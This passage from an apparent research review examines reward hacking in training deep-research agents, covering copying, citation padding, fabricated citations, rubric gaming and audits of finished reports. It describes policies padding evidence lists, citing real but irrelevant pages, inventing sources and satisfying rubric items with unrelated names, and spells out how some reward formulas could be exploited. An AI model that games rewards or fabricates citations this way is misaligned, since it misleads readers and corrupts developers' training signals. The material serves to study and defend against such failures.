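The guarantee against copying covers only what the copying test can detect, so a close paraphrase counts as authored even if the model has only replaced every fifth word. Pham and colleagues checked for such near-copies and found fewer than in the original model in 17 of 20 cases, so at least in these runs the policy had not learned to evade the test. A more practical drawback is that ASC gives no credit for admitting that the passages contain no answer. The trained model refused less often than the original even on such questions, where the judge preferred the original model's refusal. That would be a serious fault in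 a research agent, because a good report often has to say that nobody has measured something. The models also had at most 9 billion parameters and wrote around 100 words, so the method remains untested on reports that draw on dozens of pages.

### Padding a list of evidence

A reward based on the share of supported items is vulnerable to repetition as well as to copying and silence. A model can raise the share by repeating an item that is clearly supported.

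*GLoC-EHR* (2026) describes a model that reasons over patients' health records and lists its evidence in bullet points. In a development run, the reward gave credit for every supported bullet, including duplicates. Answers with ten or more duplicated bullets earned an average total reward of 0.63, while those with fewer than three earned 0.15. Duplication can raise the share of supported bullets without removing any unsupported ones. For example, if two of four bullets are supported, repeating one of the supported bullets eight more times raises the share from 0.50 to ten of twelve, or 0.83.

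This is close to citation padding, though the repeated bullets were supported and only redundant. The comparison is between answers from the same run, so it shows that the reward favoured padding but not how much padding grew during training. The revised reward divides by the number of bullets or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum guards against the opposite trick of listing only one safe bullet.

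*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports that its first reward produced padding too. A small model had to commit to just enough items to settle a question. The first reward combined recall and precision with bonuses for a sufficient set and for an exactly right one. The revised reward put half the weight on the exact set and subtracted 0.05 for each surplus item. The table shows both rewards for a question that needs three items, omitting a small penalty for each query the model makes.

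| Set the model commits to | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| The three needed items | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The three needed items and three others | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Two of the three needed items | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Under the first reward, a model unsure which items it needed scored better by including too many than by risking leaving one out. The revised reward reverses this. Applied to citations, it might discourage extra sources too strongly, since a reader loses more from a missing source than from a redundant one. It also requires knowing the exact set of correct items in advance, and a research report has no such set.

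*Cite What You Explore* (2026) limits citation padding without such a key. It trains a model to make predictions about patients from a graph of medical facts and cite the facts it used. The citation reward is 1 if the list passes every check and 0 otherwise, so extra valid citations don't increase it. The list may not exceed a maximum length or cite equivalent facts twice, and the model must have retrieved each fact. A separate judge evaluates whether the facts are relevant to the patient, so a model could still earn the citation reward with a valid but irrelevant fact.

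*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models checking medical claims give too much credit to a second paper on the same clinical trial, which is not independent evidence, even when they recognise the common origin. An agent writing the heat-pump report could exploit this by citing a field trial, its press release and three news stories about it. However, the paper studies judges and does not show that a policy has learned to do this.

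### Fabricated citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether language models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi registered his predictions and methods before querying any model. The main study compared twelve versions of open models from three families. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and versions from three later stages of post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. The models answered from memory without searching, so they were not research agents.

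The 900 questions covered American case law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but seldom cited ones, and a third about works that don't exist. The references in the answers were checked against databases and by a language model with web search. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any fabricated citation.

The first experiment tracked fabrication through post-training. On the obscure works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for these works. A model is unlikely to remember an obscure paper and cannot remember a nonexistent one, so if fabrication were only a failure of memory, questions about either should give similar results. The predicted pattern did not appear, and after he added three more models, the estimated difference was slightly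 in the opposite direction.

The number of citations rose along with fabrication. This comes closer than the padding experiments to a direct measurement of citation counts rising without support:

| Stage | Citations per answer | Odds of a fabricated citation, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.85 | 10.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 1.36 | 17.1 |
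| Final model | 1.37 | 17.0 |

Most of the increase in both columns came with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers and gets no reward. The final stage, which was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in two of the families, hardly changed either column. Preference optimisation is the stage most likely to show an effect of reward, but the estimated odds before and after it overlap widely. An answer with more citations also has more chances to include a false one, so the odds could rise even if each citation were as reliable as before.

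In the second experiment, Naboulsi changed only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, partly because they seldom cited anything. One of the base models he added later behaved like the post-trained ones, so the rate does not fall in all base models, but the rise in post-trained models held up.

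Another prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, to rule out an effect of length. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of these answers, 28.4 percentage points less often than when asked for citations. Under the originally registered procedure, which accepted every citation that the databases had matched, the gap was 12.6 points. This control doesn't remove the effect of citation count, since answers to the prompt requesting citations contained about 50% more citations. If 40% of citations were false and errors were independent, going from one citation to two would raise the share of answers with a false one from 40% to 64%. In the enlarged set of fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the main effect from 6.75 to 2.28, so citation count accounts for much of the effect but not all of it.

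In the third experiment, Naboulsi looked for signs of fabrication inside one 8-billion-parameter model by training simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activations. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones did no better than chance on citations, scoring 0.434 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on new questions. The activations carry information about whether a citation is fabricated, but this does not show that the model knows it is inventing one, or explain why it does so. He lacked the computing power to run the planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model.

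The fourth experiment tested whether a careless judge would prefer the later models' answers. The judge saw only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, and had no information about whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained answer in 85.8% of pairs. The figure was still 78.8% when Naboulsi matched answers to within one citation of each other, but many of those comparisons were between an answer with no citations and an answer with one. A stricter analysis showed that the judge was rewarding the number of citations. Such a judge would favour citation padding, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone used one like it to train these models.

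Naboulsi's answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could explain the same results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations on request even if it has memorized none. Most of the increase also came before the models had trained on any preference or reward, which supports this explanation. Establishing reward hacking would require training the same model with different rewards, such as one that counts citations and one that checks them, and comparing how often each version fabricates citations.

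Software can reject a citation that points to no retrieved text, so deep-research agents have less opportunity to invent sources. They can still cite a real page for a claim it doesn't support, as auditors have found in finished reports. Detecting this requires checking the page's content.

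## What developers of deep-research agents reported from training

Most of the experiments described so far used models that write short answers. Most of the evidence on agents that search the web and write full reports comes from developers, who describe what went wrong in training and how they changed the reward. These accounts can establish that a behaviour occurred, and those that include an ablation (a repeat of training with one component changed or removed) can also show what that component contributed. They can't show how common a behaviour is, because developers choose which failures to mention and may leave out those they couldn't fix. The developers' test scores also come largely from language models grading against rubrics, so a habit that earns points from both the training judge and the test judge looks like progress.

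### How DR Tulu's rubrics change during training

Shao and colleagues argue that fixed rubrics can slow reward hacking but not prevent it, so they let DR Tulu's rubrics change along with the policy. Before training, software runs a search for each question, and a language model writes a first set of criteria from the results. These stay in force for the whole run. Each time the question comes up in training, four steps follow:

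1. The policy searches and writes eight reports.
2. GPT-4.1 receives the question, the eight reports, the text retrieved for them and the current criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones describe flaws.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores all eight reports on every criterion, including the new ones. GRPO then updates the policy.
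4. For each criterion added during training, the software calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores. It deletes the criterion if all the scores are equal, and keeps at most the five criteria with the widest spread.

Suppose two of the eight heat-pump reports consist mostly of paragraphs pasted from a field trial. GPT-4.1 can add a negative criterion against pasting, and both reports lose points in the same training step. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of what negative criteria can catch, but they don't report how often DR Tulu copied or how much the criteria reduced it. The best measurements of copying are therefore still those from short answers.

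The rule for keeping criteria suits GRPO, because a criterion that all eight reports meet gives it no training signal. But the rule also removes criteria that have worked. Once no report pastes text, scores on the criterion against pasting have no spread, and the software deletes it. If pasting returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again, and each question comes up only about 14 times, roughly every 280 steps. A wide spread shows that a criterion separates the reports, but not that the difference matters to a reader. If GPT-4.1 proposed a criterion that rewarded a "key takeaways" section, that criterion would rank highest when half the reports had one.

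Shao and colleagues demonstrated evolving rubrics on a small scale by training a model, without search, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. At first, the rubric required only that the answer mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. When the rubric could evolve, it gained criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer. Qwen models, on which DR Tulu builds, were already known to produce such code, and nothing suggests that the judge had rewarded it. The experiment shows that new criteria can suppress unforeseen behavior, which is useful against reward hacking, though the code wasn't an example of reward hacking.

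Searching also made the criteria more specific. A language model classified 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones as stating what a report should say, compared with 22% of those that a model wrote from memory. Most of the others only named a topic, so a report could satisfy them by including the right keywords.

### What the citation reward paid for

DR Tulu's separate citation reward scores a report claim by claim. For each claim, a judge reads all the cited snippets together. It rates whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all ($r = 1$, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant to it ($p = 1$ or 0). The citation reward is

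$$0.6 \times \text{average of } \frac{2\,r\,p}{r+p} \; + \; 0.4 \times \text{share of cited snippets that exist}$$

where the fraction counts as 0 if $r$ and $p$ are both 0.

This formula can reward citation padding. If every claim in a report needs a citation, a report with no citations scores 0. A policy that can't find support can raise that to 0.4 by attaching a real but irrelevant snippet to every claim, because the first term stays at 0 but all the snippets exist. The judge also reads a claim's snippets together, so adding a manufacturer's home page next to the field trial that gives the figure probably doesn't lower the score. Shao and colleagues don't report that the policy exploited either weakness.

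DR Tulu may have started copying from its sources before training used any reward. It first learned by imitating sample runs, many written by GPT-5. Shao and colleagues reproduce one run whose answer includes a 40-word passage identical to a retrieved snippet except for a dropped abbreviation. One run can't show how common this was, but if other runs did the same, the model had already learned to copy when the citation reward began to favour it.

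The developers switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and slowed training down. In a separate comparison, they trained from that point for another 650 steps both with and without the reward. The average score over four tests was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. But in the main run, they switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, though they don't say by how much. The comparison was apparently too short to show this decline. The rubric reward alone did little to keep the policy's citations accurate.

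During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 on ScholarQA-CS2, a test of scientific literature reviews. These two measures make up half of the test's score and account for about 70% of DR Tulu's 16-point gain on it. Neither measure penalises copying, so some of the gain could come from copied text. The model is public, so anyone could compare how much of its text is copied before and after training.

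A sample report on a genetic variant has more than 30 citations to 14 sources, and many of the citations repeat the same few facts about inheritance and migraine. One is given for the remark that catalogues of variants stress the need for laboratory tests, but its source is titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". The instructions for checking support were also lenient, since the judge was to accept a source if its title looked relevant and only the title was available.

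There is no clear evidence that DR Tulu's reports grew longer during training. The length of the model's output fell, slowly rose and then fell again, but this measure includes text returned by tools, so it doesn't reliably show how long the reports were. On ScholarQA-CS2, reports by OpenAI's agent were 3.4 times as long as DR Tulu's and had 2.2 times as many citations. DR Tulu's reports are therefore not unusually long, but one can't tell whether they grew without knowing their length before reinforcement learning.

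### When the higher reward went to the worse agent

Shao and colleagues noticed that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on tests. In their main example, they trained one model from the original Qwen3-8B and another from a version that had first learned to imitate the sample runs. The first earned more reward during training but did much worse on the tests. It also used the search tools far more.

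They suggest several explanations. The tests may check things that the training rubrics left out, or the policy may have learned to write in ways that GPT-4.1-mini rewards but other judges don't. A weaker starting model may also be more prone to hacking. If all eight of its reports are poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO, in which padding has the most influence when the reports hardly differ in real quality.

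Shao and colleagues didn't test these explanations. A held-out judge could test them by re-scoring reports from both runs against the training rubrics. If the first run lost its lead, the training judge would be at fault; otherwise, the rubrics would be the likelier cause.

The final scores are mild evidence against large-scale exploitation of the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Of the four tests of long answers, only ResearchQA, which covers academic questions, used that judge as its grader, so a policy that had mainly learned the judge's quirks should have gained most there. Reinforcement learning raised the ResearchQA score by 7.2 points, compared with 14.7 on HealthBench and 16.0 on ScholarQA-CS2. The evidence is only mild because the tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

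Within a single run, reward and test scores usually rose together. When the developers ran out of credit for web searches, the search tool returned only errors and the reward fell, which suggests that the reward depended partly on what the agent found. Some of the drop may reflect missing citations, which the format reward also counts.

Short questions with known answers give better evidence of real improvement, because a padded or confident answer can't easily raise the score. Reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, yet by an early checkpoint the average accuracy on three short-answer tests had risen from 58.0% to 61.3%. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, where accuracy rose by 7.1 points, while on SimpleQA it rose by only 0.4 points.

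### What DR Tulu's ablations compare

Shao and colleagues also trained with three kinds of fixed rubric for 500 steps each. The general rubric was the same for every question, and its criteria were comprehensiveness, thoroughness, few factual errors and coherence. For each question, a model wrote closed-book rubrics from memory and search-based rubrics from retrieved documents.

| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
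|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

With the general rubric, the average hardly changed because a gain of 7.2 points on one test offset losses on the other three. This could be a sign of hacking, since adding text is an easy way to score well with a judge that grades general thoroughness. Even the search-based rubrics brought almost no improvement outside ScholarQA-CS2. All three runs used training questions about scientific literature, and the citation reward was probably active throughout, which would explain why the one test about literature and citations improved each time. Comparing the rubrics with each other is more informative than comparing the trained models with the untrained one, and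 it favours search-based criteria.

In a longer comparison, of 2,500 steps, evolving rubrics raised the average score by up to 2 points over fixed ones, and the gap widened over time. This is consistent with fixed rubrics gradually losing their value. But Shao and colleagues emphasise that evolving rubrics also bring in facts the policy has newly found, so the result doesn't show why the gap widened.

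Using a weaker judge lowered scores surprisingly little. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the criteria and judged the reports, the test average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with the large difference that Mahmoud and colleagues found between judges. But GPT-4.1-mini is also a small, cheap judge, so DR Tulu's experiment may compare two fairly weak ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted undeserved credits, which a test average can hide. Part of the 1.3-point gap may come from the criteria rather than the judging, because Qwen3-8B wrote them without seeing the retrieved text.

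Differences this small warrant caution. When the developers evaluated the final model again, its HealthBench score changed by 1.2 points, although the average over the four tests changed by only 0.1. Training the same agent twice could produce larger differences.

### Withholding credit for half-met criteria

In DR Tulu's scoring, a sentence that only mentions defrost cycles can earn half marks. The Chinese company StepFun used similar scoring for its own 32-billion-parameter agent and then abandoned it, according to its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). StepFun reports, without giving figures, that strong models agreed less with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied" than on the other two verdicts.

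The judge still gives one of three verdicts, but the software now converts them to two. A positive criterion counts only if the report fully satisfies it, while even a partial match on a negative criterion incurs the full penalty. StepFun said it did this to make the signal more consistent and stop the policy from exploiting low-quality text.

Removing partial credit changes the incentives. For example, the earlier heat-pump report's score falls from 0.65 to 0.50 because its half-done cost comparison no longer counts.

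| Change to the report | Gain with partial credit | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an empty sentence on defrost cycles ("partially satisfied") | 0.10 | 0 |
| Finish the cost comparison | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The stricter rule rewards a report only for fully covering a point, not for mentioning it in passing. This works only if the judge classifies a passing mention as partial. If the judge labels the empty sentence "fully satisfied", the sentence gains 0.20, as much as a proper section would. Mahmoud's yes-or-no judges often made this mistake. Keeping a middle verdict may help because the judge can use it for doubtful cases. The drawback of the stricter rule is that a report that covers half of a difficult point earns no more than one that ignores it.

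StepFun also trained its own judge, because having a large model check dozens of criteria for every report was too expensive. The judge first learned to reproduce a stronger model's scores and explanations, so it may also have learned that model's consistent mistakes. StepFun found that agreement with human experts depended more on good rubrics than on a capable judge. That is compatible with Mahmoud's results, in which even the strong judge rewarded answers that looked worse when judged without the rubric.

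StepFun chose a different training algorithm too, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It adds a second model, the critic, which predicts the final score from each point in the text. With StepFun's settings, the advantage of a token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the report's final reward and $V(s_t)$ the critic's prediction at that point. StepFun argues that a critic can identify harmful patterns such as repetitive loops, whereas a method without one may reinforce them when they happen to appear in a high-scoring report. That would improve on GRPO's single advantage for the whole report. But the critic learns to predict the judge's score, so it can't tell a deserved point from an undeserved one. If a padded paragraph reliably raises the score, the critic will learn to expect that as well.

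StepFun had trained evaluators compare pairs of finished reports on 70 everyday questions without knowing which agent wrote each one, and its agent received higher ratings than comparable models. These ratings are stronger evidence of quality than a rising reward curve, but they compare different agents rather than one agent before and after reinforcement learning. Because checking everything would have taken too long, evaluators were only required to verify key conclusions and figures, so unsupported details could have gone unnoticed.

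### Shortcuts around a known answer

An answer key does not prevent shortcuts either. Zhang and colleagues trained search agents that return a short answer with a cited explanation, not a report. One of their questions might ask who founded the company whose heat pumps researchers tested in Finland's coldest city. The agent should identify the city, find the test, name the company and look up its founder. If the reward depends only on the founder's name, the agent can guess a well-known company instead of finding the test.

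Their agents learned to do something similar. As training on correct answers continued, the agents made fewer tool calls and tended to work from the last few links of the chain without checking the others. On a set of questions averaging 10.1 checkable statements each, the number supported by the cited pages fell from 6.2 to 5.3. At the text limit used in training, the smaller of the two agents improved its accuracy from 22.8% to 27.8% on average over four tests, but with twice that limit, its accuracy fell from 30.3% to 28.7%.

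Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rubric reward. A language model splits each question into single statements, and a statement counts only if it passes three checks:

- The final response names everything that the statement refers to, such as the city and the company.
- The cited pages support the statement with those names filled in.
- A chain of other supported statements links it to the final answer.

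The reward is the share of statements that pass. It makes up 30% of the total, and only agents with the correct answer receive it. The next table shows the smaller agent's average accuracy at the longer limit, including versions with one part of the method changed.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7 |
| With the rubric reward | 36.6 |
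| Without the check for names | 34.3 |
| Without the check for links | 31.9 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that without the check for links, agents learned to satisfy rubric statements with names unrelated to the answer. For example, an agent might cite a genuine test of another company's heat pumps. This is one of the clearest reports of rubric hacking by an agent that searches the web, though the table shows only the loss of accuracy, not how often agents did this.

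Zhang and colleagues also guarded against citation padding by counting at most 20 cited pages per response. The judge reads the text of all cited pages together, so an extra page can add support but hardly reduce it. The limit seems to have been a precaution, since the larger agent cited only 4.3 pages on average after training.

The last row of the table, which matters most for report writing, shows that accuracy ended up below its starting point when wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that in groups with few correct answers, some wrong ones received a positive advantage. The rubric reward for a report can't be made conditional on a correct answer, because a report doesn't have one, so DR Tulu and StepFun's agent can earn rubric points with any report. This need not do the same damage, because a partly good report is still worth something to a reader,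 unlike an answer that names the wrong founder.

The method also improved the agents' reports, although they hadn't practised writing reports during reinforcement learning. On DeepResearch Bench, the larger agent scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training on correct answers alone and 42.0 with the rubric reward. The agents couldn't have adapted to the test's judge, because a different model had rewarded them in training, for a different task. Readability rose from 43.2 to 46.6 and comprehensiveness also rose, whereas Mahmoud's medical answers became more complete but less concise and less relevant. More thorough searching plausibly explains the improvement, though longer reports might account for some of it.

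In a manual check of 164 statements, the training judge assessed 95.1% correctly. But those statements came from ten runs of the agent before reinforcement learning, before it could learn what the judge would wrongly accept.

### Writing the rubric before the question

Zhang's method needs a question that breaks down into statements, which a request for a report on heat pumps doesn't obviously do. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding what a report should contain before writing the question. They argue that a rubric inferred from a finished question may omit points that the sources could address or include criteria with weak support, so the agent's expensive training runs then rely on a noisy reward.

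Their software has a language model divide a topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep. The software keeps a question in the resulting tree only if it finds documents that help answer it. For heat pumps, one branch might lead from performance in the cold to the loss of efficiency at −15 °C, with a field trial as a supporting document. The questions at the ends of the branches supply the criteria, and the model combines them into one research question. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then checks that the documents support the criteria and that the criteria match the question and don't overlap with one another. It can correct or discard faulty examples, and 9,064 of about 10,000 remained.

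StepFun also wrote the rubric criteria before the questions. It discarded an example if a criterion's role changed once the question was written, such as when an explicit requirement became one that the question only implied. Training on such examples would reward the policy for guessing what a rubric contains instead of answering the user.

Criteria based on documents make one kind of unsupported claim easier for the judge to catch. If the criterion contains the measured loss of efficiency, the judge can compare the report's percentage with it instead of relying on memory. Zhu and colleagues also use each question only about once in reinforcement learning, so the policy has little chance to learn a particular question's rubric. DR Tulu's policy trains on the same questions repeatedly, though part of the rubric changes between repetitions.

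The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent matched or surpassed DR Tulu on three tests, and Zhu and colleagues report that it used roughly a thirteenth as much computing time for reinforcement learning. Doubling the number of training examples improved it further. Less noisy criteria would be expected to speed up learning, but faster learning doesn't show how much of the reward was undeserved. The criteria also cover only what the tree contains. If the report includes an invented saving on heating bills that no branch mentions, the rubric score stays the same, and only the citation reward might catch it.

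## Audits of finished reports by people and claim checkers

An auditor checks each factual statement in the report against the cited source, so an audit can catch an invented saving on heating bills even if no criterion mentions one. If the audit result isn't used in the reward, the policy also can't learn what the checker overlooks.

### How an audit checks a report

Most audits begin with a language model listing the report's factual claims and the web addresses cited for each. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how deep-research agents revise their reports, includes a prompt for this step and a second prompt that gives a judge one claim and the text of its source. The judge answers "supported", "insufficient" or "contradictory".

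Suppose the heat-pump report states that efficiency falls by half at −15 °C and that this adds €300 to a winter's heating bill, citing one field trial for both. An auditor counts two claims. If the trial measured a fall of 40%, it contradicts the first claim, and if it didn't measure bills, its support for the second is insufficient. The "insufficient" label also covers claims whose cited page no longer loads.

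A claim that fails this check is hallucinated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattributed if a retrieved page supports it but the report cites a different one. Someone who sees only the report often can't tell which kind of error it is.

Audits differ in how they treat a claim with several citations. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) checks the claim against each source separately and scores each pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If the paragraph on running costs makes one claim with four links, and only one supports it, the average is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. DR Tulu's citation reward could give the same paragraph full marks for support because its judge reads a claim's snippets together. Scoring pairs therefore catches citation padding better.

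Other claims have no citation at all. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checks both cited and uncited claims across the whole report. This is difficult in practice because a conclusion often repeats a finding without repeating its source. *Thomson* (2026), which describes how developers trained and evaluated models for deep research and other tasks, handles this with a second pass. If a claim has no support in its own paragraph, a judge compares it with the claims already verified elsewhere in the report.

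None of these checks detects what a report leaves out. *DRBench Pro* (2026) measures omissions by applying the same criteria to the material the agent retrieved and to the report it then wrote. If the retrieved pages fully cover ten criteria and the report covers seven of those, the report has retained 70%. This helps distinguish poor writing, where retention is low, from poor search, where the retrieved material itself covers too little. The benchmark tests seven language models this way on 24 cases. Some omissions do not harm the reader, since a report has to be selective.

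### How often the cited sources fall short

*DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep-research agents, puts citation accuracy at 40% to 80% depending on the system, and finds that large fractions of statements have no support in the listed sources. On debated questions, the systems often gave one-sided and highly confident answers. The deep-research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but just as prone to leaving out the other side. This is mild evidence against the idea that report writers are especially overconfident, though the audit compared modes of finished products rather than a model before and after training.

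The problem seems smaller in financial reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) finds that 10% to 20% of claims can't be verified from their citations. One report said the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited, from the authority itself, gives the date as 3 November. Another report said Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys was priced at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but the link it cited didn't work. The researchers couldn't find the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and concluded that it had never existed. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the archive doesn't hold every page, but either way readers can't use the link to check the claim.

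The two audits define and count failures differently, so one can't conclude that agents are more careful about finance.

Poor searching can't explain all such errors. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six recent systems received a set of papers and had to describe how far these had already answered a research question. In 38 cases a system claimed that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checkers rejected 26 of those claims. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the share rejected runs from 38% to 100%. When asked to check the claims themselves, the systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones, so they could apparently recognise most of the errors on a second look.

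In a larger group of 138 wrong claims of this kind, 58% to 90%, depending on the system, came with an acknowledgment that the question was still open. These answers reached the right conclusion but misdescribed the source, so they would get full credit under a criterion that covers only the conclusion.

### High scores on poorly supported reports

A developer who trains on a quality score needs to know whether the score falls when the evidence gets worse. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by OPPO's agent team, provides data that can help check this. To build a test called FINDER, the team had seven experts expand the questions in DeepResearch Bench's 100 tasks and added 419 checklist items on structure, analysis and sourcing. It then ran commercial and open agents on the test.

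The team reports errors only as a score, $S = 100\cos\left(\frac{E}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$, where $E$ is the number of failures on the 100 tasks. The last column of the table converts this score back to the number of failures in the writing stage, which include invented content, padding, poor structure and departures from the requested format.

| Agent | Report quality | Checklist items passed (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Writing failures |
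|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 51.0 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.3 | 66.6 | – | 87 |
| o3 Deep Research | 46.3 | 57.5 | 66.0 | 71 |
| MiroFlow (English) | 42.2 | 72.2 | 22.7 | 90 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 41.6 | 51.6 | 5.3 | 80 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 30.1 | 67.5 | 18.2 | 69 |

Kimi K2 had the second-highest quality score but three times as many writing failures as the leader. MiroFlow passed the most checklist items, but fewer than a quarter of its citations were accurate. Across the ten entries with both figures, the rank correlation between checklist items passed and citation accuracy is only about 0.16, where 1 would mean the two rankings match. Ten entries are too few to rule out a real relation, but a checklist score can't replace checking the sources.

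The judge scores each report's quality by comparing it with a reference report written by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so it isn't surprising that the same agent came first.

*REPORT-OPS* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because only one component changed. The system writes operational reports for high-performance computing centres and was not trained on a judge's score. The paper compares its reports with and without a gate, which is software that holds back claims lacking evidence. With the gate, the share of claims with proper support rose from 40.6% to 90.1%, while the share of reports that passed the quality threshold went from 70.4% to 68.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training a policy on that pass rate would therefore not have rewarded it for holding back unsupported claims.

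*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), which tests reports based on both text and images, describes the same mismatch. Many models score well on the report as a whole but much worse on its citations, intermediate claims and final answer.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

OPPO's team also sorted the errors in about 1,000 reports. Language models from five companies read accounts of the failures and proposed labels, which the team merged into 51 concepts and then into 14 types. Three experts annotated samples of 24 or 54 runs and spent about five hours after each round settling their disagreements. The team then coded 36 runs by two agents it had left out earlier, and none of the errors needed a new type.

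Invented content was the most common type of failure, at 19.0% of all failures recorded. It covers terms, methods or references that sound professional but have no factual support. Too little searching came next at 16.3%, followed by shallow analysis at 11.1%. Failure to cross-check important or conflicting information made up 8.7%. These percentages are shares of recorded failures, not of the text the agents wrote.

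Redundant padding accounted for only 2.5%. That seems low given how much answers lengthen under rubric training, but language models did much of the labelling, and they may flag padding less often than a human reader would. The audit also found that padding and invention were separate problems. Reports with invented content tended to be short and false, while padded reports tended to be long and disorganised. Penalising length is therefore unlikely to reduce invention.

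*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* found that fabrication tended to occur together with poor retrieval, although its name for the leading type of failure, "strategic content fabrication", suggests a purpose. An agent that has to write a section on running costs but finds no figures may make some up, whatever reward it was trained on.

Four experts also coded reports by two of the agents, and their coding matched a language model's with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. But these figures measure agreement on the three broad categories of reasoning, retrieval and writing. People and models might agree that a failure occurred in the writing and still disagree about whether the agent invented content.

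### Rubrics written entirely by people

People can write and check the grading criteria instead of reading every report. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this at Scale AI for *ResearchRubrics*, which has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second reviewed them until both experts were satisfied, and a third made an independent final check. No language model suggested criteria, because people who only review a model's draft may anchor on it. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and worked on familiar subjects, but were not necessarily specialists in them.

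The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. Negative criteria penalise likely errors and digressions. The best commercial agents of the time, from Google and OpenAI, satisfied less than 68% of the rubrics on average. According to Sharma and colleagues, the agents mostly missed what the question left implicit or reasoned poorly about the material they found.

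Criteria that check only whether something is present are still weak when people write them. Most of the criteria concern explicit or implicit requirements, such as the implicit requirement that an answer about a medical treatment also mention side effects or costs. A passing mention could satisfy that criterion as easily as one written by a model. Other criteria cover whether references support the claims or whether the text is concise, so these rubrics should be harder to exploit than ones that only list topics, though how much harder depends on the judge that applies them.

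### How reliable are the auditors?

People audit reports poorly when they work alone and check only once. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave doctoral-level specialists claims from deep-research reports and secretly mixed in some with known labels. The specialists got only 60.8% of those right. The researchers therefore let an automatic checker challenge any label with evidence, and an expert decided whether to change it. After three more rounds, the experts' accuracy was 90.9%. The automatic checker reached 83.4%, well above a specialist working unaided.

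Unreliable labels hide differences between agents. Suppose the share of unsupported claims rises from 15% to 20% during training, and auditors are right 60.8% of the time whether or not a claim has support. The share they mark as unsupported then rises only from 42.4% to 43.5%. At 90.9% accuracy, it would rise by about four points.

Automatic checkers flag too many claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 claims that a checker had rejected, which came from models answering medical questions, not from research agents. Only 284 were real hallucinations. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong to reject them, and the remaining 87 fell into other classes. Many of the real errors were subtle, such as a shifted dose limit or a treatment that "should be considered" presented as one that "is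 recommended".

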